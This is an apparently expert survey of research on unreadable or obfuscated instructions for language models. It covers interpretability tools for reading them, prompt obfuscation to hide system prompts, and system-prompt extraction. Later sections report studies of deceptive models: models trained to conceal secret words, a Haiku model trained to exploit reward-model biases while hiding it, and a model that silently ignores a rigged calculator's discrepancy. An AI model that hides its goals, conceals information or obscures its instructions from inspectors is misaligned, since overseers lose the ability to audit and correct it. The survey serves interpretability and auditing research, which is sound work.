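They also applied the logit lens to strings from which they had removed the noise. One plain text says that Brandon sold 86 geckos last year and twice as many the year before. From the jumbled words, the lens produced a sequence that includes "He sold he 86 sold twice". The researchers see this as a sign of reordering. But the lens shows which word the model predicts next, and "sold" is a likely prediction after "Brandon He" whether or not the model has understood the whole text. Two published examples also don't show how often the order improves.

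Finally, the researchers trained a probe to read grammatical structure from the hidden states of Llama-3-8B. On ordinary English sentences, it learned a matrix W such that

‖W(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of grammatical links between words i and j

They then applied it to the unreadable string about EcoGardens. Part of the resulting tree linked "EcoGardens", "initiative", "launched" and "sustainable", roughly matching the original sentence. But such a probe can produce a tree for any string, and the researchers chose the sensible part themselves. They did not report how often random strings yield something similar.

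None of these experiments changes the supposed reconstruction inside the model to see whether the answer changes. One could test this with the shuffled text, which contains the same words but leads to fewer correct answers. If copying the hidden states at those words from the unreadable string into the shuffled one raised accuracy, that would show the search had improved how the model represents them. If copying the states at the noise tokens also raised accuracy, those tokens would be contributing to the answer too.

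### Training on unreadable instructions

Duan and colleagues also used the strings to train models. They took LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and searched for an unreadable version of each. The answers stayed in plain English. They then compared base models fine-tuned on this data with the same models fine-tuned on the shortened plain instructions. GPT-4o judged which models gave better responses to a new set of ordinary requests, with a correction for length.

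A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that the two kinds of training worked equally well. The models trained on unreadable instructions won 49.8 per cent of the time for Llama-3-8B, 47.1 for Gemma-2-9B and 52.2 for Llama-3-70B, an average of 49.71. (Elsewhere the paper gives the average as 48.82.)

These models may have learned much of what they needed from the answers, without learning to understand the strings, since their test requests were in plain English. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on LIMA's answers without the instructions. Compared with models trained on the full pairs, the answer-only models won 43.3 per cent of the time for Llama-2-7B and 43.7 per cent for OLMo-7B, while the base models without this training won 2.4 and 4.7 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore required no instructions, readable or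 not. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) trained models in the same way and also found that they could process instructions.

Base models already seem able to match answers to requests. Hewitt and colleagues gave the base version of Llama-2-7B an instruction and compared the probabilities of the correct answer and of an answer to a different instruction. The correct answer was more likely in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent after instruction tuning. The base model does not usually produce such answers, but it can learn to do so by training on the answers alone.

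To isolate what models learn from the strings, Duan and colleagues trained more versions, some with empty instructions and others with random tokens instead. The table shows average accuracy (%) on MixEval, a set of questions with known answers.

| Base model | Plain | Unreadable | Empty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7 | 54.7 | 51.6 | 49.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5 | 60.5 | 58.2 | 52.6 |
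| Llama-3-70B | 76.0 | 74.8 | 63.1 | 62.7 |

Training with unreadable instructions beat training with empty ones by only two or three points for the smaller models, but by nearly twelve for the largest. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3-8B did best after training with empty instructions. But when it had to write its own answers, it scored 55.4 per cent after training with unreadable instructions, compared with 46.7 for empty ones and 58.3 for plain ones. All three models had their lowest overall average after training with random tokens. Random tokens may teach a model that answers are unrelated to requests, while an unreadable string still contains words that connect the two.

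Milder damage to the training instructions matters even less. In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) deleted, shuffled, replaced or misspelled some of the words in about 123,000 training instructions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B scored 65.8 per cent after training on intact instructions and 66.0 per cent after training with every instruction damaged. When the test instructions were damaged, the scores were 60.7 and 61.2 per cent respectively, so training on damaged instructions hardly made the model more robust.

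Training on unreadable arithmetic problems had a clearer effect on how well models answered such problems. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned four models on GSM8K and tested them on 654 new problems in unreadable form. Average accuracy was 31.8 per cent after training on unreadable problems, 20.6 after plain ones, 14.5 after empty ones and 11.9 after random tokens. The models must have learned something that carries over to new strings, but it could be specific to the search that produced them, which always starts from shuffled words and uses the same kinds of replacement.

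### Plain questions about disguised facts

The main question-answering tests gave a model an unreadable fact followed by a plain question, so it had to decode the information but not the instruction. The request in the translation check was also plain. In the LIMA experiment, the instructions were unreadable during training but plain in the test.

The GSM8K test comes closer because the disguise seems to cover the whole problem, including its question. But every item was an arithmetic problem and the models had just been trained on arithmetic, so they did not have to recognise the task from the string.

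As with evil twins, a better test would follow each unreadable instruction with a readable word. For example, the word "deep" could follow unreadable versions of "Give the opposite of the word" and "Translate the word into French". If the model answered "shallow" to the first and "profond" to the second, it would have to be getting the task from the unreadable string. Asking it to translate the same strings back would then show whether it follows only the instructions it can translate.

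## Instructions hidden to keep them confidential

Companies often adapt a general chat model to their product with a system prompt, and outsiders have extracted many of these prompts by questioning the model. A company that wants to keep its instructions secret needs a hidden version that the model follows as if it were the original, but that nobody who obtains it can turn back into the original. Duan and colleagues, by contrast, looked for unreadable strings that a model could translate back into the plain sentence.

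Users sometimes want to hide their prompts from whoever runs the model. For example, a hospital using a model on someone else's server may not want the operator to read what it sends. One proposed solution is to scramble the model's representations so that the operator can run the model without understanding what it is processing.

### A substitute that behaves like the original

In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2025) replaced a readable system prompt with an unreadable one that has the same effect. Let s be the original prompt, s′ the substitute and u a user's question. The optimisation starts from random tokens and looks for the s′ that minimises

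Σ [ CE(s, s′, u) + KL(s, s′, u) ]

The sum runs over a set of sample questions. The first term, cross-entropy, is low when the substitute gives a high probability to the tokens of the original prompt's answers. The second is the KL divergence between the two output distributions. The formula doesn't penalise a substitute for resembling the original, so the method relies on the random start to keep the substitute unreadable.

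Pape and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 800 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers. They optimised the substitute on 640 questions and tested it on the other 160. The substitute, unlike an evil twin, has to work on new questions, because a system prompt stays in place while the questions change.

The original prompts had up to two parts. One was a task, such as answering a question directly or summarising an article. The other was a style, such as writing like a pirate, like a robot or in verse.

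### Why vectors hide more than tokens

The token version uses a gradient-guided search, much like the one for evil twins, to find a string of ten tokens. For "Reply with a pirate accent." the search found "ScødCreatureáhnout-equ narration Speak pirate tone". The string for "Answer like a robot." contains "Use robotic behavior". Anyone who obtained these strings could guess the instructions. When the researchers added a penalty for fluent text, the strings became less readable, but the answers became less like the original ones. Few tokens other than words about pirates seem to produce a pirate accent reliably.

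The other version uses a soft prompt, which supplies the vectors directly instead of having the model look one up for each token. At each position, the token search must choose from about 128,000 vectors, one for each token in Llama 3.1's vocabulary, while a soft prompt can use any point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The optimisation can also follow the gradient in small steps instead of jumping between tokens. The resulting vectors need not correspond to any words.

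To use a soft prompt, the owner needs access to the model's input vectors, which a text-only interface does not provide. The soft prompt is also specific to the model it was optimised for.

### How much of the behaviour survived

Pape and colleagues compared answers with eight measures: four of shared words and phrases, two of shared characters and two of meaning. The table shows one measure of wording, BLEU, and one of meaning, cosine similarity. BLEU scores two texts from 0 to 100 by the word sequences they share. Cosine similarity compares vectors that a separate model computes for the two texts. The last column compares two sets of answers to the original prompt, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random.

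| Hidden part | Measure | No instruction | Tokens | Soft prompt | Original, twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering and style | BLEU | 18.1 | 33.0 | 40.3 | 37.1 |
| | Cosine | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Question answering only | BLEU | 41.9 | 48.0 | 55.2 | 48.9 |
| | Cosine | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| News summaries only | BLEU | 31.7 | – | 69.0 | 64.4 |
| | Cosine | 0.73 | – | 0.93 | 0.92 |
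| Real persona prompt | BLEU | 28.1 | – | 40.4 | 36.3 |
| | Cosine | 0.74 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |

With both task and style hidden, the token version closed 79 per cent of the BLEU gap between no instruction and the original prompt. The soft prompt scored higher than the original did when compared with itself. A substitute can do this while losing some of the original's behaviour, if its answers are more consistent. Suppose the original leads to answer A 60 per cent of the time and to answer B otherwise. Two runs of it then agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. A substitute that always gives A agrees with the original 60 per cent of the time, even though it never gives B. Pape and colleagues suspect that soft prompts make answers more consistent.

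The scores also benefit from selection, because the researchers checked each substitute on the test questions throughout the optimisation and reported the best value for each measure. They reason that an owner would also choose the best version, but an owner can choose only one, and the best BLEU and the best cosine similarity may come from different steps. A third set of questions, used only once at the end, would give a fairer estimate.

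For question answering alone, the model did nearly as well with no instruction, because a question already shows what to do with it. The news articles are better evidence that a soft prompt can convey a task, because nothing in an article shows that it should be summarized, and the model's answers without an instruction were much less like the original ones.

The real prompt came from a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT configured with written instructions. The prompt describes an affectionate anime character in four sentences. The soft prompt reproduced the character's giggles and winks in answers to TruthfulQA questions. The real prompt mostly sets a tone, though the researchers call it long and complex. They chose it for its style rather than for a specific task.

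### Rules that the sample questions never test

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports worse results from a more demanding evaluation. (This is a third team with a first author named Yang.) The team tested the method on 50 system prompts, with about 100 ordinary requests for each, and a language model rated from 1 to 10 how well the answers preserved the original function. The substitutes scored 4.5 on Llama-2-7B and 5.2 on Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers kept the readable prompt and only added an instruction not to reveal it, the scores were 6.6 and 7.3, so even a light change scored well below 10.

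They also built three applications on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The substitute preserved the function of a short persona prompt but not of a long prompt full of rules, and its results were unstable in an application that had to consult outside documents. The software accepted only text, so this part of the evaluation used tokens instead of vectors. Because Yang and colleagues propose a competing method, which keeps the original text in place, they may have had less reason to tune the older method carefully.

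Their explanation is still plausible, because the optimisation can only preserve behaviour that its sample questions bring out. Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer in German whenever someone mentions an invoice. If none of the 640 questions mentions an invoice, a substitute that drops the rule scores as well as one that keeps it. The same limit may apply to other methods that learn from examples of behaviour. *You Can’t Steal Nothing* (2025), for instance, stores the instruction in a vector that it adds to the hidden states. This method scored between 5.0 and 5.6 in the same evaluation.

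### How much of the wording others could recover

Pape and colleagues also tried to recover the original instructions. When they could only question the model, they often obtained a readable system prompt in full but recovered no part of the instructions behind the soft prompts. With complete access to the model and the vectors, they recovered a few telling words, such as "pirate accents", surrounded by nonsense, but never the full meaning of an instruction.

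These results concern the prompt's wording, and anyone who asks the model a question will still notice that it talks like a pirate. A substitute that preserves this behaviour must contain enough information, together with the model, to produce it, so the abstract's claim that the hidden prompt contains no information from which to draw conclusions about the original cannot be literally true. The experiments support the narrower claim that particular attempts to extract readable text mostly failed.

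### The same computation under other labels

Information can be fully present and still unreadable if an observer doesn't know how the model arranges it. Take a hidden state with three dimensions. The first represents "find the opposite", the second "translate into French" and the third "the word is hot". On the antonym prompt, the state is

h = (3, 0, 1)

The model scores each possible answer by multiplying the state by a list of weights and adding up the products. Let the weights be (1, 0, 2) for "cold" and (0, 1, 2) for "chaud", the French for "hot":

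- cold: 1·3 + 0·0 + 2·1 = 5
- chaud: 0·3 + 1·0 + 2·1 = 2

Now someone secretly moves the first dimension to the end, in the state and in both lists of weights. The state becomes (0, 1, 3), and the weights become (0, 2, 1) for "cold" and (1, 2, 0) for "chaud":

- cold: 0·0 + 2·1 + 1·3 = 5
- chaud: 1·0 + 2·1 + 0·3 = 2

The scores are identical because each number is still multiplied by the same weight. In general, (Pw) · (Ph) = w · h for any permutation P. A step that applies the same function to every dimension separately, as in the middle of an MLP, produces the same values in the permuted order, so one can permute a whole network this way by adjusting all its weights to match.

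An observer who uses the old labels will read (0, 1, 3) as a weak request for a translation and no request for an opposite. Applying the old weights to the new state gives 6 for "cold" and 7 for "chaud". This is in effect a logit lens with the wrong output step, and it produces a plausible but wrong answer.

Permuting the states would break only tools carried over from the old arrangement. A probe trained on the permuted states would perform exactly as well as one trained on the original states, because it would learn the same weights in their new order. Activation patching would also give the same results, as long as both runs used the permuted model.

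An observer could try all six possible orders of three dimensions, but GPT-2-small has 768 dimensions, and 768! orders are far too many to try. Even so, secrecy is not guaranteed, because a permutation loses no information and leaves regularities that an observer may be able to use. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) describes a family of confidentiality schemes built from secret permutations and invertible linear transformations, and reports recovering tokens from one of them.

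### GPT-2 with a secret vocabulary

In *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, Florencio and Barton (2025) tested how scrambling affects interpretability. They randomly renumbered GPT-2's vocabulary, so that the number for "Mary" might now belong to another word, but did not permute the hidden dimensions. They then trained a new model from scratch on ten billion tokens of educational text. The model had GPT-2-small's design, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and they compared it with OpenAI's standard GPT-2-small.

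Both models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The researchers subtracted the wrong name's score from the right name's score and traced which components raised or lowered the difference.

In the standard model, patching showed that the important information was first at the second "John". It moved to the last position between layers 6 and 8, and the later layers changed little. In the scrambled model, the information moved in roughly the same way, but the effects were spread over more positions, and layers 9 to 11 kept altering the result. The MLPs contributed little in either model, except for the one in the first layer, which seems to enrich the token vectors for the layers above.

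The results for individual heads are contradictory. Florencio and Barton report no difference between the models when they analyze each head's direct contribution, with heads 6 and 9 of layer 9 helping most in both. But in their patching analysis, the same two heads do not help consistently in the scrambled model. The reported match would also be surprising. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to have the same function in the same numbered head.

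Florencio and Barton conclude that scrambling leaves the model's performance and the broad path of its computation intact but makes fine-grained analysis much noisier. The evidence for intact performance is thin, and they give no accuracy for the scrambled model. They used the standard model's HellaSwag score of 29.55 per cent to decide when to stop training, so a similar score would partly reflect that choice. Even an equal score would be only slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

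It is also doubtful that the renumbering caused the noise. Before training, every token's vector is random, and the token's number only determines which vector and output position it uses. Renumbering therefore only changes which token gets which random vector. The scrambled model should be statistically the same as an ordinary GPT-2 trained on the same text from another random start. The more diffuse patching results could come from the random start, the different training text or the amount of training. Training an ordinary GPT-2 on the educational text, ideally from several random starts, would show whether any difference remains.

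The researchers also knew more than an outsider would. To compare the scores for "Mary" and "John", they had to know which token numbers stood for those names. An operator without the mapping could still patch hidden states and see scores change, but could not tell which words the scores were for.

All these results come from one study, which used one mapping, eight prompts and a model design from 2019. They do not show how a large current model would behave. They also do not show how a model would process an instruction, because the test sentences contain none and the model completes them by following a pattern in the text.

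### What a failed inspection proves

An inspector may fail to find the task in a hidden prompt because it isn't there. In the question-answering experiment, the model could get the task from the question, so a substitute prompt could score well without encoding it. The substitute could also have lost a rule about invoices if no sample question tested it. An inspector can check the first possibility by removing the hidden prompt, and the second by asking questions that only the missing rule would affect. If the model summarises bare articles only when the soft prompt is present, something in the soft prompt must cause it to do so.

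The task may also be present in coordinates that the inspector does not know. An inspector who can obtain examples with known tasks can test this by training a new probe on the scrambled system's hidden states. If the new probe passes the usual controls and succeeds where an older probe failed, the older probe missed information that was present.

The tool may be too weak, as the logit lens can be when a task has no obvious name. An inspector should therefore try the tool first on a readable prompt for the same task, then on hidden prompts known to work.

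A small calculation shows why both checks matter. Suppose a tool detects the task in 90 per cent of readable prompts that contain it, and reports it by mistake in 5 per cent of prompts that do not. If presence and absence seemed equally likely beforehand, a negative result would lower the probability of presence to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 10 per cent

But if the tool detects only 10 per cent of hidden tasks, the probability after a negative result is

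0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 49 per cent

The second inspection has revealed almost nothing, although the tool performed well on readable prompts.

The later layers are a promising place to study soft prompts. Pape and colleagues changed only the vectors that enter the model, not its weights, so the layers still have to turn a soft prompt into something the rest of the model can use. The hidden states from a readable prompt for the same task can serve as a reference because they are in the same coordinates. One could check whether the lexical task heads output "summary" when the soft prompt precedes an article, or apply one of the methods that describe soft prompts in words. One could then run the patching comparison suggested for evil twins, copying the soft prompt's hidden states into a run on a different article with no instruction. If those states produced a summary of the new article and states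 from random vectors did not, the model would have formed a usable representation of the task from the unreadable vectors.

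## Reading the hidden task out of a model in words

A probe can find only the tasks that a researcher has listed beforehand, and the logit lens returns only single words. Activation verbalisers avoid both limits by producing whole sentences. Given a hidden state from a run on a disguised prompt, a verbaliser would ideally return "find the opposite of the word". However, a language model writes that sentence, and it can write a plausible one whether or not the hidden state contains the task.

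### Putting a hidden state into a second prompt

In Patchscopes, Ghandeharioun and colleagues use activation patching to read a hidden state instead of testing its effect. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt under study and store the hidden state at one token and layer.
2. If necessary, transform the state, for example to fit a different model.
3. Run a model on a second prompt, which contains a placeholder, up to a chosen layer.
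4. Overwrite the placeholder's hidden state with the stored one and let the run continue.

The second prompt determines what kind of information the model gives about the stored state. If the prompt consists of words each repeated after an arrow, the model tends to write the word that the state stands for. If the prompt is "Tell me facts about X", with the state inserted at X, the model writes a description based on that state. The logit lens is a special case in which the state goes directly to the last layer, so no other layers process it first.

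When the researchers took the state at the last word of "Alexander the Great" from successive layers, the descriptions were first of Great Britain, then of the Great Depression, and finally of Alexander. The model apparently needed several layers to connect "Great" with the words before it. The researchers also tested Patchscopes on twelve tasks that involved extracting facts and commonsense attributes from hidden states. Without using any training data, it did significantly better than trained probes on six tasks and about as well on five.

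The layers after the insertion can add information of their own. Suppose the stored state comes from the word "France" and the second prompt is "The capital of X is". If the model writes "Paris", the state may have contained only "France", and the second run may have supplied the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of those layers. The inserted state is the only information from the original prompt that enters the second run.

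A correct description of the antonym task may therefore not show that the first run was looking for an opposite. If a hidden state contains "hot" and "cold", the second run could recognise them as opposites and describe the task correctly, even if the first run had produced "cold" by association.

### Descriptions of soft prompts

*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) applied Patchscopes to soft prompts, the trained vectors that companies could use to keep instructions confidential. Earlier researchers had matched each vector to a word in the vocabulary, which could produce irrelevant or even contradictory text. The paper's method, InSPEcT, takes the hidden states that the model forms from the vectors and inserts them into another prompt. This prompt lists a few other tasks, such as "Identify the type of this email: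 spam or not spam", followed by one placeholder for each vector, where the hidden states go. The model should then continue the list with a description of the hidden task.

The researchers trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on two Llama models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion. They omitted the task of classifying what type of answer a question requires from the results because accuracy and description quality were both low. The table shows the seven-billion-parameter model's descriptions of the other four tasks.

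| Dataset | Task | One of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Positive or negative film reviews | Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative |
| SST-5 | Film reviews in five grades | by which I would classify it: good or bad |
| AGNews | News in four topics | World, Technology, Business, Sports, and Politics |
| Subj | Subjective or objective text | subjective, objective, or both? |

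These are among the better ones. Another description for Subj was only "(Learning Objective 1)".

For each task, Ramati and colleagues trained three soft prompts at each of four lengths (7, 14, 28 and 56 vectors) and saved versions throughout training. They scored each description by the fraction of the task's labels it contained and by how many words it shared with a reference description. The best descriptions contained every label and scored 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1 for shared words. Both scores tended to rise with the soft prompt's accuracy and length. For the newer Llama model, however, scores dropped slightly at the highest accuracies, probably because of the shortest prompts. The researchers suggest that longer prompts score better because each vector has to hold fewer features of the task.

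The link with accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. Training an SST-2 prompt makes the model more likely to answer "positive" or "negative", so the hidden states may favour these two words. A description could then contain both labels even if the states don't represent the task of judging sentiment. It would help to also score each description against the references for the other tasks.

A description can also omit something that the model uses. For SST-5, which has five grades, the descriptions often listed only "good", "bad" and "neutral", and the researchers suggest that these soft prompts may not capture all five. But with such prompts, the model still labelled 43 per cent of the "terrible" reviews correctly and called another 50 per cent "bad".

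The researchers found a closer link with behaviour on SNLI, a dataset where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in it are misleading clues, such as "outside", which often occurs when the second sentence does follow. When a description contained one of these words, the model was generally biased towards the corresponding answer; otherwise the bias was about zero on average. This is still a correlation. For future work, Ramati and colleagues suggest testing causation by editing a description, turning it back into vectors and measuring how the model's performance changes.

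### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Patchscopes relies on an ability the model was not trained for. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which instead fine-tunes a model on hidden states paired with questions and correct answers. The researchers know the answers because they control the conversations the states come from. For example, a system prompt might tell the assistant to be formal, and the question might be "What is the assistant's tone?" Some training examples include only states from the user's message or the assistant's reply, so the model has to infer the instruction from its effects.

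Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added two kinds of training data to make the method more general. The first consists of yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review is positive. In the second, the oracle receives the hidden states for up to 20 tokens and has to produce the text that came before or after them. This second task can use any text because it requires no labels. In total, they used about a million examples.

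An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. Its prompt gives the layer number, a row of placeholders and a question. At each placeholder, the researchers add the examined state v to the oracle's own state h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The fraction keeps only the direction of v, and multiplying it by ‖h‖ gives the added vector the same length as the oracle's own vector, h. States from different layers are therefore added at a consistent scale.

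The researchers mainly tested the oracles on tasks unlike their training. One task used models that others had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method using internals on all four auditing tasks, and the best method of any kind on three.

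Oracles trained only on the questions about system prompts came within the margin of error of the earlier internal methods on the secret-keeping tests. But they were sensitive to how they were trained. When they had to identify a user's gender, which the model had learned to conceal, their accuracy was 91 per cent with the best learning rate and 65 per cent with the next best.

### When an oracle's answer can be trusted

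An oracle nearly always gives an answer, even when it is guessing. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a way to tell good answers from bad ones. They tested four oracles on 20 secret words, asking each oracle 6,000 questions.

In one method, the researchers asked the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. In another, they sampled 20 answers and used the share that gave the most common word. In a third, they compared the probabilities the oracle assigned to the 20 possible words instead of letting it answer freely. They compared the methods by AUROC, which here is the chance that a right answer receives a higher confidence than a wrong one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

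| Oracle | Right, free answer (%) | Right, 20 options (%) | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, 20 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41 | 65 | 52 | 83 | 94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23 | 53 | 40 | 85 | 94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22 | 59 | 50 | 72 | 92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43 | 55 | 53 | 89 | 96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, because Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time and Qwen3.6-27B was on average more confident when it was wrong. Agreement between samples was much more informative, and comparing the 20 options worked best. Comparing the options also raised accuracy, because most of the wrong free answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which were not on the list. So the oracles had extracted more from the hidden states than their free answers showed.

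A researcher could use the same approach for disguised instructions by having the oracle choose between antonyms, translation and capitals. But like a probe, this requires a list of tasks. The probabilities of the options always add up to 100 per cent, even if the model has not recognised any task. The list should therefore include "no clear task", and the researcher should check how often the oracle chooses it for prompts without an instruction.

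Accuracy also depends on the layer. When Torrielli and colleagues compared layers, accuracy for Qwen3.6-27B was 6 per cent with hidden states from halfway through the model and 41 per cent with states from three quarters of the way through. An oracle that fails to find a task at one layer may still find it at another.

Further training can also make an oracle miss something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words ("leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book"). They then trained a separate oracle on hidden states from each copy, expecting it to specialize in that copy. All the oracles had the same questions and answers, and only the source of the hidden states differed.

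The opposite happened. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the hidden word 94 per cent of the time. The rate was 71 per cent for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret, and only 35 per cent for those trained on a copy with the same secret. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model tended to miss "leaf" but find "moon", and the oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

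A probe could still read the hidden word from the oracle's late layers. When the researchers removed the effects of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word rose again. A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the trace of the secret in every training example because no answer depended on it.

The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret, and the experiment covered only one base model and five words. Still, the same problem could arise with instructions. If a company trains an oracle only on conversations that contain the company's system prompt, the oracle may stop reporting that prompt, and a good average score on other tasks would not reveal the failure.

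### Rebuilding a hidden state from its description

Oracles need training questions with known answers, which limits what researchers can teach them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this requirement. Their method, from Anthropic, uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the describer, receives a hidden state h and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the hidden state. The training makes the rebuilt state ĥ as close as possible to the original, by minimising the average of

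‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − mean state‖²)

A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean state would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be readable. In early experiments, some describers drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction improved, much as the search for evil twins produces gibberish that works on a model. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each hidden state. They also penalised the describer for moving too far from this style. Afterwards, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the score does not seem to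 depend on a code hidden in the wording.

The descriptions led to some findings that the researchers confirmed by other means. In one test, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and a separate analysis of its features supported this. In another case, an early version of the model had answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language.

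Many details in the descriptions are wrong. For a passage on Korean history, one description mentioned a chronicle that was not in the passage. Claims were right more often if they were about the general topic rather than specific details, or if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Reconstruction improved during training, but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and testing any conclusion separately.

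### Recovering a state without explaining it

A description can be good enough to rebuild a hidden state and still be wrong about what the state does. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, using the example of a state that is active on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". A description might mention those words and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the words, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

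The same could happen with antonyms. Suppose the model has read "deep" and is about to write "shallow". We could describe it as looking for the opposite of "deep", or as continuing with a word that often appears near "deep". Both descriptions pick out much the same hidden state, so both might allow a good reconstruction, but the model is following the instruction only if the first is correct.

Šekrst and Geld reinterpret existing experiments and offer no new ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Deleting false claims related to the text also did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld argue that this pattern reflects how close a claim is to the content of the state, not whether it is true. All of the deleted claims were about the input text, so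 the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing.

A stronger reply to their objection comes from experiments that change the description and observe the model. When Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", its hidden state at the end of the line led to a description that mentioned "rabbit" several times. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the original state:

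Δ = ĥ(edited text) − ĥ(original text)

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength. The edit worked about half the time, producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector may simply have made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt specified a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The vector must have affected something the model uses to choose the number, because the edit did not add the answer itself. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce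 it through Anthropic's public interface.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the state is causally connected to the choice, but not that it is a belief about rewards, since it could equally be a representation of the instructions. This distinction matters less for disguised instructions, because a representation of the instructions is what one is looking for.

### What the describing model already knows

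The describer in a natural language autoencoder starts as a copy of the model under study, so it begins with the same knowledge. This makes one of the method's best results harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that others had trained to have a hidden aim. Its training had included invented documents about an Oxford study of biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It had then learned to exploit many of these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so.

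An automated investigator that could question the model and read the descriptions found the root cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study, although the researchers had used only generic text to train the autoencoder that produced them. But its describer began as a copy of the altered model, so it already had some knowledge of the study and may have needed only a faint hint in the hidden state to fill in the rest.

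An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned can use the information whether it came from the hidden state or from the describer. The source matters more to someone who wants to know what a particular hidden state contains. To check the source, one could give the same describer hidden states from the original Haiku 3.5, which never read the invented documents. If the describer still mentioned the study, that part of the description would be coming from the describer.

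Autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned the individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias. This is some evidence that the hidden states matter, because the choice of layer would probably make less difference if the describer had relied only on its own knowledge.

Some tests of activation oracles largely rule out prior knowledge. In one, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva". They asked the oracle for details such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, accuracy was about 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a model with no oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was 35 per cent. The facts were neither in the prompt nor in the oracle's training, so at least some of the right answers must have come from the hidden states.

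A disguised instruction offers neither of these protections. The task is still in the prompt, and the describing model may know how to read it. Given the hidden states for "Gvie the oppstoie of the wrod", the describing model might reconstruct the scrambled text, repair it and report that the task is to find an opposite. That description would be correct even if the model under study had never worked out the instruction.

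### Plain, disguised and wrong-task prompts

A test for disguised instructions therefore has to show that the description matches the task and that the described task affects the answer. Showing the first requires using the same input word, such as "deep", with two tasks, each in a plain and a disguised form. The percentages in the table are invented to show what a clear result might look like.

| Prompt | Right answer | Descriptions that mention opposites (%) |
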